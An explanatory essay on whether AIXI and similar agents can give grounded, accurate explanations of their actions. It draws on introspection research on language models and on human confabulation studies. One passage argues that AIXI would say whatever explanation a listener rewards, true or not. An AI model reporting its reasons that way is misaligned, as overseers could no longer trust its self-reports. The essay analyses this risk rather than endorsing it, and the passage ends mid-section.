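# Whether a universal reinforcement learner can explain its own reasoning

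## What a universal reinforcement learner is and why it is called a black box

A universal reinforcement learner is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to gain reward in every environment of a very broad class, usually every environment that a computer program could generate. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI can be defined in one line, and theorists treat it as an upper limit on what a learning machine could achieve.

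AIXI models the world, but its definition does not include a model of its own thinking, so it is unclear whether AIXI, or any agent like it, could give a true answer to the question "why did you do that?" What such an answer would have to contain depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step the agent performs an action, and its environment returns an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. Reward can be rare. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. An observation together with its reward is called a percept, and the record of all actions and percepts so far is called the history.

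The environment and the agent's policy are two rules that together describe everything that happens. The environment takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. The policy takes the history and gives the next action. Some policies choose randomly among several actions with fixed probabilities, but AIXI's does not.

A good action now may pay off only later, so agents of this kind compare totals. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return at time $t$ as

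$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \cdots\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. The expected value of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is then

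$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[R_t \mid h,a]$$

This is the average return in environment $\nu$ if the agent takes $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on, with each possible future weighted by its probability.

Most practical work adds assumptions that make learning easier. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that the usual ones are that the current observation holds everything relevant to the future and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Universal reinforcement learning drops both. Its policy takes in the entire history because something the agent saw a thousand steps ago might still matter.

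### How AIXI chooses

If the agent knew its environment, it could choose its actions by computation alone. It would search through every possible future and take the first step of the best plan. Hutter proposed AIXI for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

A universal reinforcement learner begins with a list of every program, however odd, that could take in actions and put out percepts. Each program is a hypothesis about what the world is.

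Each program then receives a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a simple world starts out far more probable than a complicated one. This weighting is a numerical form of Ockham's razor and comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s.

Evidence shifts the weights. A program that always gives the same output for the same input drops out as soon as it gets a percept wrong. For hypotheses that deal in probabilities the change is gradual, and Aslanides and colleagues write it as

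$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, $\nu(e)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percept $e$ that arrived, and $\xi(e)$ is the weighted average of that probability over all the hypotheses, where $\xi$ is called the mixture. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave $e$ a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave $e$ a lower one.

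Finally the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this into one expression. With $e_i$ for the percept at step $i$ and $r_i$ for the reward it contains, it comes to this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

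It is easiest to read from the right. The letter $p$ stands for a program and $\ell(p)$ for its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs which, when fed the actions from step 1 to step $m$ (written $a_{1:m}$), put out exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$. The last sum is therefore the total weight behind one particular course of events, past and future together. The round bracket holds the reward still to come in that future, from the current step $k$ to the final step $m$ of the agent's life. (This simple version has a fixed lifetime and no discount.)

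Further left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will take the best action available at that step. They alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. At the far left, $\arg\max$ returns the best action and discards its expected value, so the agent's output alone tells us little about its reasons.

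### Two doors

An example with two hypotheses instead of infinitely many shows the arithmetic. An agent faces two doors, and a lamp lights the left one. Opening a door yields a reward of 1 or 0.

Hypothesis 1, with weight 0.8, puts the reward behind the lit door with probability 0.9 and behind the other with probability 0.1. Hypothesis 2, with weight 0.2, makes the lamp irrelevant: the right door pays with probability 0.8 and the left with probability 0.2. (Under AIXI's scheme, starting weights in a ratio of four to one would mean that the first hypothesis has a description two bits shorter.) For a single choice the expected values are:

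- left door: $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$
- right door: $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$

The agent opens the left door. If it finds the reward, the weight of hypothesis 1 rises from 0.8 to about 0.95. If it finds nothing, the weight falls to one third. In that case, the next time the lamp lights the left door, the agent opens the right one, because the values are now 0.43 for left and 0.57 for right.

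Suppose the agent plans over two rounds, the lamp stays on the left, and each round is a fresh draw. Opening left both times regardless of the outcome has an expected total reward of 1.52. Opening left and then reconsidering raises this to 1.552, and the extra 0.032 comes from what the agent learns in the first round. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration, so information adds value only through the later reward it makes possible.

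In this tiny world the agent's reasons are fairly plain. It opened the left door because the lamp hypothesis had most of the weight, and that hypothesis favoured the lit door. Its behaviour reveals these reasons only in part. Had the lamp lit the right door, both hypotheses would have favoured that door, by 0.88 to 0.12 overall, and an observer could not have told whether the agent was following the lamp or simply favoured the right-hand door.

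AIXI's choices are also less perfect than the word "optimal" suggests. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the same starting weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI can explore too little, and a bad set of starting weights can permanently ruin its performance. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's web demonstration of these agents, states that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's expected reward converges on the true value over time, but the policy itself need not approach the best one. The agent can therefore become accurate about the results of its own choices while staying wrong indefinitely about options it never tries. If it then said it rejected an option because that option was worse, it could be honestly reporting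 a mistaken estimate.

### Black box to whom

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The term is unclear unless the observer is identified, and writers on learning agents use it in at least three ways.

A black box is usually opaque to an outside observer. AIXI is an unusual case because anyone can read its definition, but its behavior depends on weights over an infinite list of programs. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that good learners normally end up this way. The essay cites Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A short, readable algorithm would then come to look like noise because of everything it had learned. Wyeth calls the essay intuitive speculation, and Legg's theorem supports only part of the argument. Still, large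 neural networks fit the description, since fairly simple training procedures produce complex networks.

Elsewhere, "black box" refers to the world, whose inner workings the agent cannot see. *The AIXI Architecture* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes the most general form of learning as an exchange with a "black-box computer" whose program the learner has to guess from its inputs and outputs. AIXI solves this problem, given unlimited computation.

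The remaining use of "black box", and the one that matters for self-explanation, is for the agent's own cognition, which may be opaque to the agent itself. In the two-door case, the agent calculates the number 0.76, but its percepts contain only a lamp and a reward, so it never receives 0.76 as a fact it could learn about. AIXI's hypotheses are about whatever turns its actions into percepts, and AIXI is outside the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" for this reason. Hutter asked whether AIXI is self-aware, in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself and its own algorithm, but left the question open.

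An agent can be transparent to its engineers but opaque to itself. Engineers who log the four numbers 0.8, 0.2, 0.76 and 0.24 can see exactly how an agent works even if it has no access to its own states. In principle, an agent could also have good access to its own states while its builders have none. Tools that let developers inspect a system therefore do not, by themselves, make the system able to explain itself.

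### What anyone has built

Nobody can run AIXI, even on an arbitrarily fast computer. Some functions that no program can compute outright still have an "anytime algorithm", a program that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped, and whose answers eventually settle near the correct one. Hutter said in 2012 that AIXI had such an algorithm, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it does not if the horizon is infinite and value is defined in the original way. One reason is that no such algorithm can reliably establish that two actions have exactly the same value, even though either action would then do. The other is that the original definition of value assumes the agent survives forever. The paper fixes both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting an agent that comes within a small margin of the best. That version does have an anytime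 algorithm, though not a practical one.

Cruder approximations do run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces the list of all programs with a method from data compression that predicts the next bits from recent ones, and replaces the exhaustive search with a sample of simulated futures, 500 per decision during learning. It tests the agent on nine small problems, including noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to play without being given the rules.

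One of the nine, called Tiger, is a harsher version of the two doors. A tiger waits behind one door and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time.

These programs are still very far from AIXI. Aslanides and colleagues wanted an agent to weigh every possible layout of a small maze, but calculated that a six-by-six grid with only two kinds of tile already gives $2^{36}$ hypotheses, about 70 billion. In one of their set-ups, they settled for an agent that knew the maze and was unsure only where the reward was. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that practical algorithms that scale up from the theory are still hard to find.

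A universal agent also need not store its reasons the way AIXI does. Until recently, every established universal agent was model-based, meaning it used explicit hypotheses about the environment. Kim and Lee built the first that is not model-based and proved that, under certain conditions, it eventually acts almost as well as possible. Their agent learns to predict the return of each action directly, without simulating the world or planning ahead. In the two-door example, it might arrive at the same 0.76 and 0.24 without considering any hypothesis about lamps. An explanation that mentioned the lamp rule would then describe reasoning the agent never did.

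None of these programs can explain its actions in words. The Tiger agent, for example, can only listen, open the left door or open the right door. Language models can answer a "why" question in words, so researchers have run most of the relevant tests on them. Developers first train these models to predict text and then tune them, partly by reinforcement learning. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. Language models are not universal reinforcement learners, so results about them can be extended to AIXI only by argument.

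### Three parts of the question

AIXI's definition allows for speech. Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot, with actions that drive the limbs and a loudspeaker. Suppose the two-door agent also has a loudspeaker, and someone asks it why it opened the left door.

The weight of 0.8 and the gap between 0.76 and 0.24 produced the agent's action. Its answer about why it acted can be based on these numbers only if they reach the process that produces the answer, and AIXI's definition contains no channel for passing them there.

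An agent with only two hypotheses can easily explain its reasoning in terms the listener understands, such as "the lit door usually has the reward." The full AIXI would have an infinite list of programs, none of them labelled "lamp" or "door", so reading out their weights would not explain its reasoning to anyone.

AIXI's explanations of its own reasoning may not be true, because it chooses what to say the way it chooses every other action, by expected reward. If it expects a listener to reward "I had a feeling about the left" more than an accurate explanation, it will say that, even if it has good access to its reasoning and the vocabulary to describe it.

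## What it takes to explain one's own action

The two-door agent opens the left door and plays "because it was lit" through its loudspeaker. Whether that is a true explanation depends on what "because" means here and on how the agent came to produce those words.

### Causes, reasons, justifications and predictions

Many things caused the agent to open the left door. The battery had charge, an engineer had chosen the starting weights, the lamp was on the left, and the arm's motor worked. If any one of these had been different, the agent might have done something else.

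A reason is a cause that produced the action by counting in its favour when the agent chose. The lamp hypothesis, with its weight of 0.8, was a reason because it raised the value of the left door above that of the right. The battery was a cause but not a reason, since it would have powered either choice. Many philosophers would require more of a reason, but this minimal sense suits an agent defined by arithmetic.

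A justification shows that an action was good, but it need not have played any part in the choice. Suppose an agent chooses the left door, and an engineer later finds that this door gave a reward in 900 of its last 1,000 trials. The agent can cite that figure to justify its choice, but the figure cannot explain the choice, because the agent did not have it at the time.

An agent can predict its own actions without knowing the reasons for them. Someone who has watched it open the lit door fifty times can predict that it will do so again, without knowing anything about its weights or hypotheses. The agent can make the same prediction if it keeps a count of its own actions.

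Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications to work out what people expect from an explanation. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, hardly ever the full list. Miller also found that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. So if someone asks an agent "why left and not right?", "because it was lit" may be a better answer than a printout of the agent's weights and values, and it can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything.

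### Accurate reports and grounded reports

Anyone can check the explanation "because it was lit" by moving the lamp. If the lamp had been on the right, the agent would have opened the right door. The explanation is accurate because it matches how the agent behaves.

A report can be accurate regardless of what produced it. The loudspeaker might play a recording of "because it was lit" after every choice, unconnected to the rest of the agent, and be right by luck. A report is grounded if the same internal states that produced the action also caused the report. For example, a circuit could read the weight of the lamp hypothesis and mention the lamp only when that weight is high enough to determine the choice.

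The difference shows when the agent changes its mind. Write $w$ for the weight of the lamp hypothesis. With the lamp on the left, the agent opens the left door as long as

$$0.9w + 0.2(1-w) > 0.1w + 0.8(1-w)$$

which works out as $w > 3/7$, or about 0.43. One disappointment at the left door is enough to take $w$ below that. After that the agent opens the right door wherever the lamp is. The recording goes on crediting the lamp and is now wrong, while the circuit stops mentioning it. A single correct answer could have come from either device, so it takes a series of answers, given while the agent's reasons are changing, to tell them apart.

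Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. If someone rewired the agent so that a high weight produced "because it was dark", the report would be grounded but false. To rely on the agent's next answer, a listener needs reports that are both grounded and accurate. Writers on AI often call an explanation "faithful", by which some mean accurate and others mean grounded.

### Connecting the words to the action

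Even when an internal state does produce the words, it may not be the state that produced the action. Three arrangements are possible.

The agent might keep a second copy of its weights. It would update both copies from the same percepts, using one to choose actions and the other to explain them. The copies agree as long as both work properly, but the explanation comes from a state that the agent didn't use to choose the action.

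The words and the action might instead share a cause, with a single stored weight affecting both the choice of door and the choice of sentence.

The agent might instead compose the sentence "follow the lamp" first and then open whichever door the sentence picks out, so that the report is a cause of the action. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar view of people, on which those who report their thoughts are inferring a story about themselves. Once they have put the story into words, it constrains what they think and do next, so even if it was false of the first choice, it could become true of later ones.

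An engineer has to intervene inside the agent to find out which of the three arrangements it has, for example by resetting the weight behind the words from 0.8 to 0.3, or by replacing the sentence with a different one before the agent acts. Watching the agent is not enough. Moving the lamp is not enough either, because the words and the door respond to the lamp in all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Reset the weight behind the words | Swap the words |
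|---|---|---|
| Side copy | The words change and the door does not | The door stays the same |
| Shared cause | The words and the door both change | The door stays the same |
| Words first | The words and the door both change | The door changes |

Both tests assume that the engineer can change one thing and leave the rest alone. A change that disturbed the whole agent could alter its words and its choice of door in any combination. Where the tests work, they show that reports from a side copy can be accurate for years without being grounded.

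### Stricter definitions of introspection

An agent has introspective access if its internal states can affect its reports without the agent having to observe its own behaviour. An agent whose words and actions share a cause has this access. An agent with a side copy has it too, but its reports come from the wrong state. An agent that infers "I seem to follow the lamp" from its record is not using introspective access, even if the conclusion is correct.

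Researchers disagree about how much more than this introspection requires. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition for language models, under which a system introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to this definition with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly says "I have a fever", and the fever caused the answer, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

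Song and colleagues require privileged access, which means that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computing or less. The process behind the report need not be perfectly reliable. Because the comparison is by amount of computing rather than time, having a slower machine does not put the third party at a disadvantage.

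How fully the two-door agent meets this condition depends on how many rounds it has played. After a thousand rounds, the agent can read one stored number. An outsider who saw the same rounds and knew the starting weights and the updating rule could calculate that number, but only by processing the whole record. After one round, the outsider needs only one line of arithmetic, so the agent has almost no advantage.

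Privileged access is a particular problem for universal learners. Everything AIXI computes follows from its definition and history, so an outsider with the same history and as much computing power could reproduce every weight. AIXI could have privileged access only if the computing it did to act does not count towards the computing its report requires. Song and colleagues' wording seems to allow that, since they would attribute privileged access to a system that can easily read off what an outsider could find only with a computationally intensive probe.

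Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, instead limit the outsider's evidence to the model's inputs and outputs. They say a language model has "strict" privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode that quantity in a form the model can use, and an observer with only this evidence cannot reliably recover it. Researchers have begun to test language models against conditions of this kind, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports some negative results.

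*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. It points out that a neural network uses its internal states for everything it does, including sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, which nobody calls introspection. The paper therefore adds the condition that the report must come from a second-order representation, meaning a state that represents something about another of the system's states, such as "my answer was a guess". It compares this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions.

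Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They say the evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal" would be stronger if the state responded to many kinds of abnormality and the rest of the system used it, for instance to lower its confidence. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from whatever cue usually accompanies the abnormality.

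### Looking inward, inferring and looking at the world

The second-order condition belongs to one family of theories about how people know their own minds. David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense theories, on which the mind scans its own states much as the eyes scan a room. Peter Carruthers holds instead that people infer their own thoughts in the same way they infer other people's. Alex Byrne has developed a further view, which philosophers usually trace to Gareth Evans, that people answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. To find out whether they believe it is raining, for example, they look out of the window.

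The two-door agent illustrates the limits of each method. Suppose it opens the lit left door and finds nothing, so it trusts the lamp less. Someone then asks why it opened that door.

If the agent uses an inner sense to scan its current weight, it will find that it puts little trust in the lamp, which is true now but was not true when it chose. To answer correctly, it would need a stored copy of the old weight, 0.8. If it instead infers its reason from its behaviour, it has only one action to go on, so, like an outside observer, it can't tell whether it followed the lamp or preferred one side.

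Byrne's method works well for present beliefs. If someone asks the agent whether it believes the right door is the better bet, it only has to compare the doors to see that the answer is yes. But if it tries to explain its past action by comparing the doors again, it will find no reason for having opened the left one. The method gives the right reason for an action only while the agent still has the beliefs that led to it.

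### A log and an alarm

Two very simple programs show how much the definitions differ. In the first, the two-door agent prints a log line at each choice, "lamp 0.80, left 0.76, right 0.24", directly from the variables it is using. The second, an example from Singh and colleagues, is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of one of a network's internal states, a measure of the overall size of the numbers in it, passes a threshold. The rule is based on the supposition that tampering with the network tends to raise this norm.

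The log is accurate and grounded, and the agent that prints it has introspective access. The agent also has privileged access when reading the numbers takes less computing than reconstructing them. But it fails the second-order condition, because the print command only copies values and the program never treats them as facts about itself. Printing the log therefore resembles an inner sense but falls short of one. It doesn't fit the other theories either, because the agent doesn't infer anything from its behaviour or look at the doors again.

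The alarm also has a direct causal route from an internal state to a report, so it meets the lightweight definition whenever it is correct. It can also pass the test of privileged access if outsiders have no easy way to measure the norm. Singh and colleagues use the alarm to argue that meeting both conditions is still not enough. The alarm responds to the size of the norm rather than to tampering, so an odd but innocent input that raised the norm would set it off, while tampering that left the norm unchanged would not. Like the log, the alarm works without inference from behaviour or observation of the world. Even a correct alarm does not explain why the agent acted as it did.

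The log contains the numbers that determined the agent's action, so a listener who knew what they stood for would have a true answer to "why did you open that door?", even though the log fails the second-order condition. A second-order representation becomes important when the question is about the reasoning itself, such as whether the agent was guessing. An agent could therefore give true explanations of its actions without introspecting in Singh and colleagues' sense, provided that its reports were grounded and accurate.

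### People who do not know why

All these definitions are hard to apply to people, who explain themselves fluently and sincerely but leave no record of their thinking to check the explanations against. How well people explain themselves also matters to the claim that machines are held to a stricter standard than people.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence against them. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

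In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect, but these reports did not match the cues' real effects. For some cues nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the cue could have influenced.

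Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. They typically then tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

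In a 1966 experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave some people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people tolerated four times as much current as those who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 questioned said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. In a typical answer, one person said they had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks.

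Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly cause such behaviour and report that, without looking inward at all. If they are right, people will give the correct cause when it is plausible, and outsiders will be correct just as often.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job, in which the experimenters had varied five details: her looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence the ratings. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 (1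 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation), and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, a forerunner of Song and colleagues' condition. The readers' reports about intelligence were accurate, but this comparison could not show whether they were grounded. The outsiders were already at 0.98, so the readers had almost no room to do better even if they had introspective access.

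### Objections to the 1977 studies

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence was often only one cause among several. In the detergent study, 10 per cent of people gave the expected answers without any cue, so about half of those who gave them after a cue would probably have done so anyway. Their explanations, such as "my mother uses Tide", may have been correct. The studies also do not rule out that people could report such influences under other conditions, for instance with training or if someone interrupted them in mid-thought.

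In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that the review of earlier research was selective, that the new data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted, and that the comparison with outsiders was confounded. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that participants had some access to their cognitive processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the question in the stocking study was about the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. The distinction is fair. Position may have made the last pair seem softer, and the shopper may then have chosen it for that reason. "It felt softer" would be a true report of the shopper's reason, even if the shopper had no idea that position had caused the feeling. This reading fits the stocking study better than it fits Maier's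 cord study, where people credited a hint that had no effect.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

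Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Including switches they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27 per cent at the time. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jams and teas, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, shoppers missed it at least half the time.

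Some participants praised a feature that only the switched face had. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. It also matches the side-copy arrangement, because these participants based their explanations on the photograph in their hand, which had played no part in their choice. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it.

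Raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for real choices and for switched ones. This result rules out using a speaker's confidence or fluency as a sign that a report is grounded. It does not establish the radical reading Johansson and colleagues mention, that ordinary explanations are confabulated too. True and false accounts can sound alike and still have different sources, and a few participants described the face they had originally picked while holding the other one.

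### People who know their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people did far better. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes of each option set out in a table. The experimenters told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Only 40 per cent of participants added up all the attributes in full, as earlier studies had assumed everyone does, and the rest used simpler rules.

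The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes study had predicted 0.44. Of 147 experts, three predicted 0.80 and none predicted a higher figure. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants also identified the exact combination of rules they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

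About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When those people were excluded, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues then showed each outside observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants were not paid for accuracy, but their average correlation was still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This result meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977 and comes close to meeting Song and colleagues' condition, although nobody measured how much computing either side did.

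The result contradicts the stocking study less directly than it seems to. Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people had in front of them and were deliberately weighing, which are reasons in the sense used above. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no cause to think of as reasons. People may know a good deal about the considerations they weighed but very little about other influences on their choices.

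A table of nine labelled attributes is a favourable setting even for reporting reasons. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found a much weaker match between actual and reported weights, with an average correlation of 0.39. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one from Morris and colleagues, who correlated the nine weights within each person, while the school study correlated each attribute across people.

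The participants' advantage over observers could also have come from memories of earlier choices outside the experiment, or from theories about themselves that no observer shared. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against these explanations. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their participant in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers. They call introspection plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

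They suggest a more decisive experiment. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give an attribute, in ways they would find hard to guess. If people's reports changed to match, neither memory nor theory would easily explain the match. An engineer could run the same test on the two-door agent by resetting a single number.

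## Why AIXI has no view of its own reasoning

The two-door agent could print "lamp 0.80, left 0.76, right 0.24" because someone had added a command that copied its variables into its output. Hutter's definition of AIXI includes no such command. The argument that AIXI cannot explain itself starts from there:

1. AIXI's hypotheses describe how percepts follow from actions, and the actions enter them only as inputs.
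2. So no hypothesis is about the computation that selects the action.
3. A grounded report on an action needs a route from that computation to the report.
4. So AIXI, as Hutter defined it, cannot give a grounded report on its actions, although it can learn to utter explanations.

### Actions are only inputs

The opening premise is true by definition. Leike and Hutter note that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, so it assigns no probabilities to actions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call the actions "contextual" for this reason. The updating rule takes the actions as given, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the percepts that follow them, not the actions themselves.

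Suppose the two-door agent opens the lit left door, and an outside observer thinks it either always opens the lit door or picks at random. If the observer initially considered these theories equally likely, they should now favour the first by two to one, because the action had a probability of 1 under the first theory and 1/2 under the second. The agent does not update its own weights until the door is open and it receives the percept.

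Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and has no reason to think the game is computing the player's decisions.

### Learning about the machine from outside

The inference from this to "no hypothesis is about the computation" is less secure, because AIXI's list contains every program, including some that simulate a room containing a robot with a computer inside it.

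Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) is the best-known dispute on this point. It is mainly about self-preservation, in particular whether an AIXI robot might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot understand that the anvil would destroy its mind. A character named Rob speaks for Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, answers him.

Xia proposes to teach AIXI about its hardware through safe experiments. For example, engineers hold a magnet to a fuse, and AIXI sees its right arm slow down. After enough such lessons, it has a correct model of its own machinery. Commenters on the dialogue added that a robot with a camera sees its own hand at work, as people do. It would also hear what people say about it. If its engineers often remark that it weighs hypotheses by simplicity, AIXI will learn to predict such remarks and could make them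 itself.

This reply is right that AIXI could come to know its body well and could accurately say, "I opened the left door because the lamp theory was ahead." But it would have inferred this from the same evidence that anyone else in the room had.

The reply also leaves out the link between the machine AIXI sees and the choices AIXI makes. In the dialogue, Rob grants that AIXI could predict the output of a sensor pointed at its own memory. But AIXI would still assume that its future actions will come from correct updating on its memories, whatever happened to the hardware that stored them. If a magnet slows the arm, the arm's movement no longer matches the action AIXI chose, and AIXI can learn from the mismatch, as Cole Wyeth argues in AIXI's defence in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025). If a magnet instead changes the stored weight of the lamp hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.3, the agent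 chooses the right door and its arm goes there, so there is no mismatch to learn from.

In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Paul Christiano considered whether AIXI could adopt a hypothesis in which the computer it sees is the source of its movements. He imagined an agent like AIXI running on a physical computer with one input wire and one output wire. One model of the world feeds the agent's chosen actions into the output wire and leaves the rest to physics. Another ignores the chosen actions and lets physics determine everything, including what the computer puts on the wire. Both predict the same percepts, but the physics-only model is shorter because it need not specify where in the universe the actions enter, which Christiano guesses would take 10,000 bits. It would therefore receive nearly all the weight.

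The model that correctly traces the movements to the computer would also have no effect on what the agent does. A model that ignores the action gives every action the same expected reward, and adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is highest. So models with far less weight would determine the choice instead.

Wyeth objects that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, so a model that uses them has a perfect and very short account of where they came from. This does not fully answer Christiano, whose 10,000 bits are needed to locate the wire. A better objection is that the physics-only model has to compute the agent's actions, and no program can compute AIXI's. Christiano's result therefore applies at most to approximations of AIXI.

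The second premise needs rewording for those agents. An agent of AIXI's kind can have hypotheses about a computer that reasons as it does. But a hypothesis in which that computer is the only source of the agent's actions cannot help the agent choose one.

### The same weights choose the words

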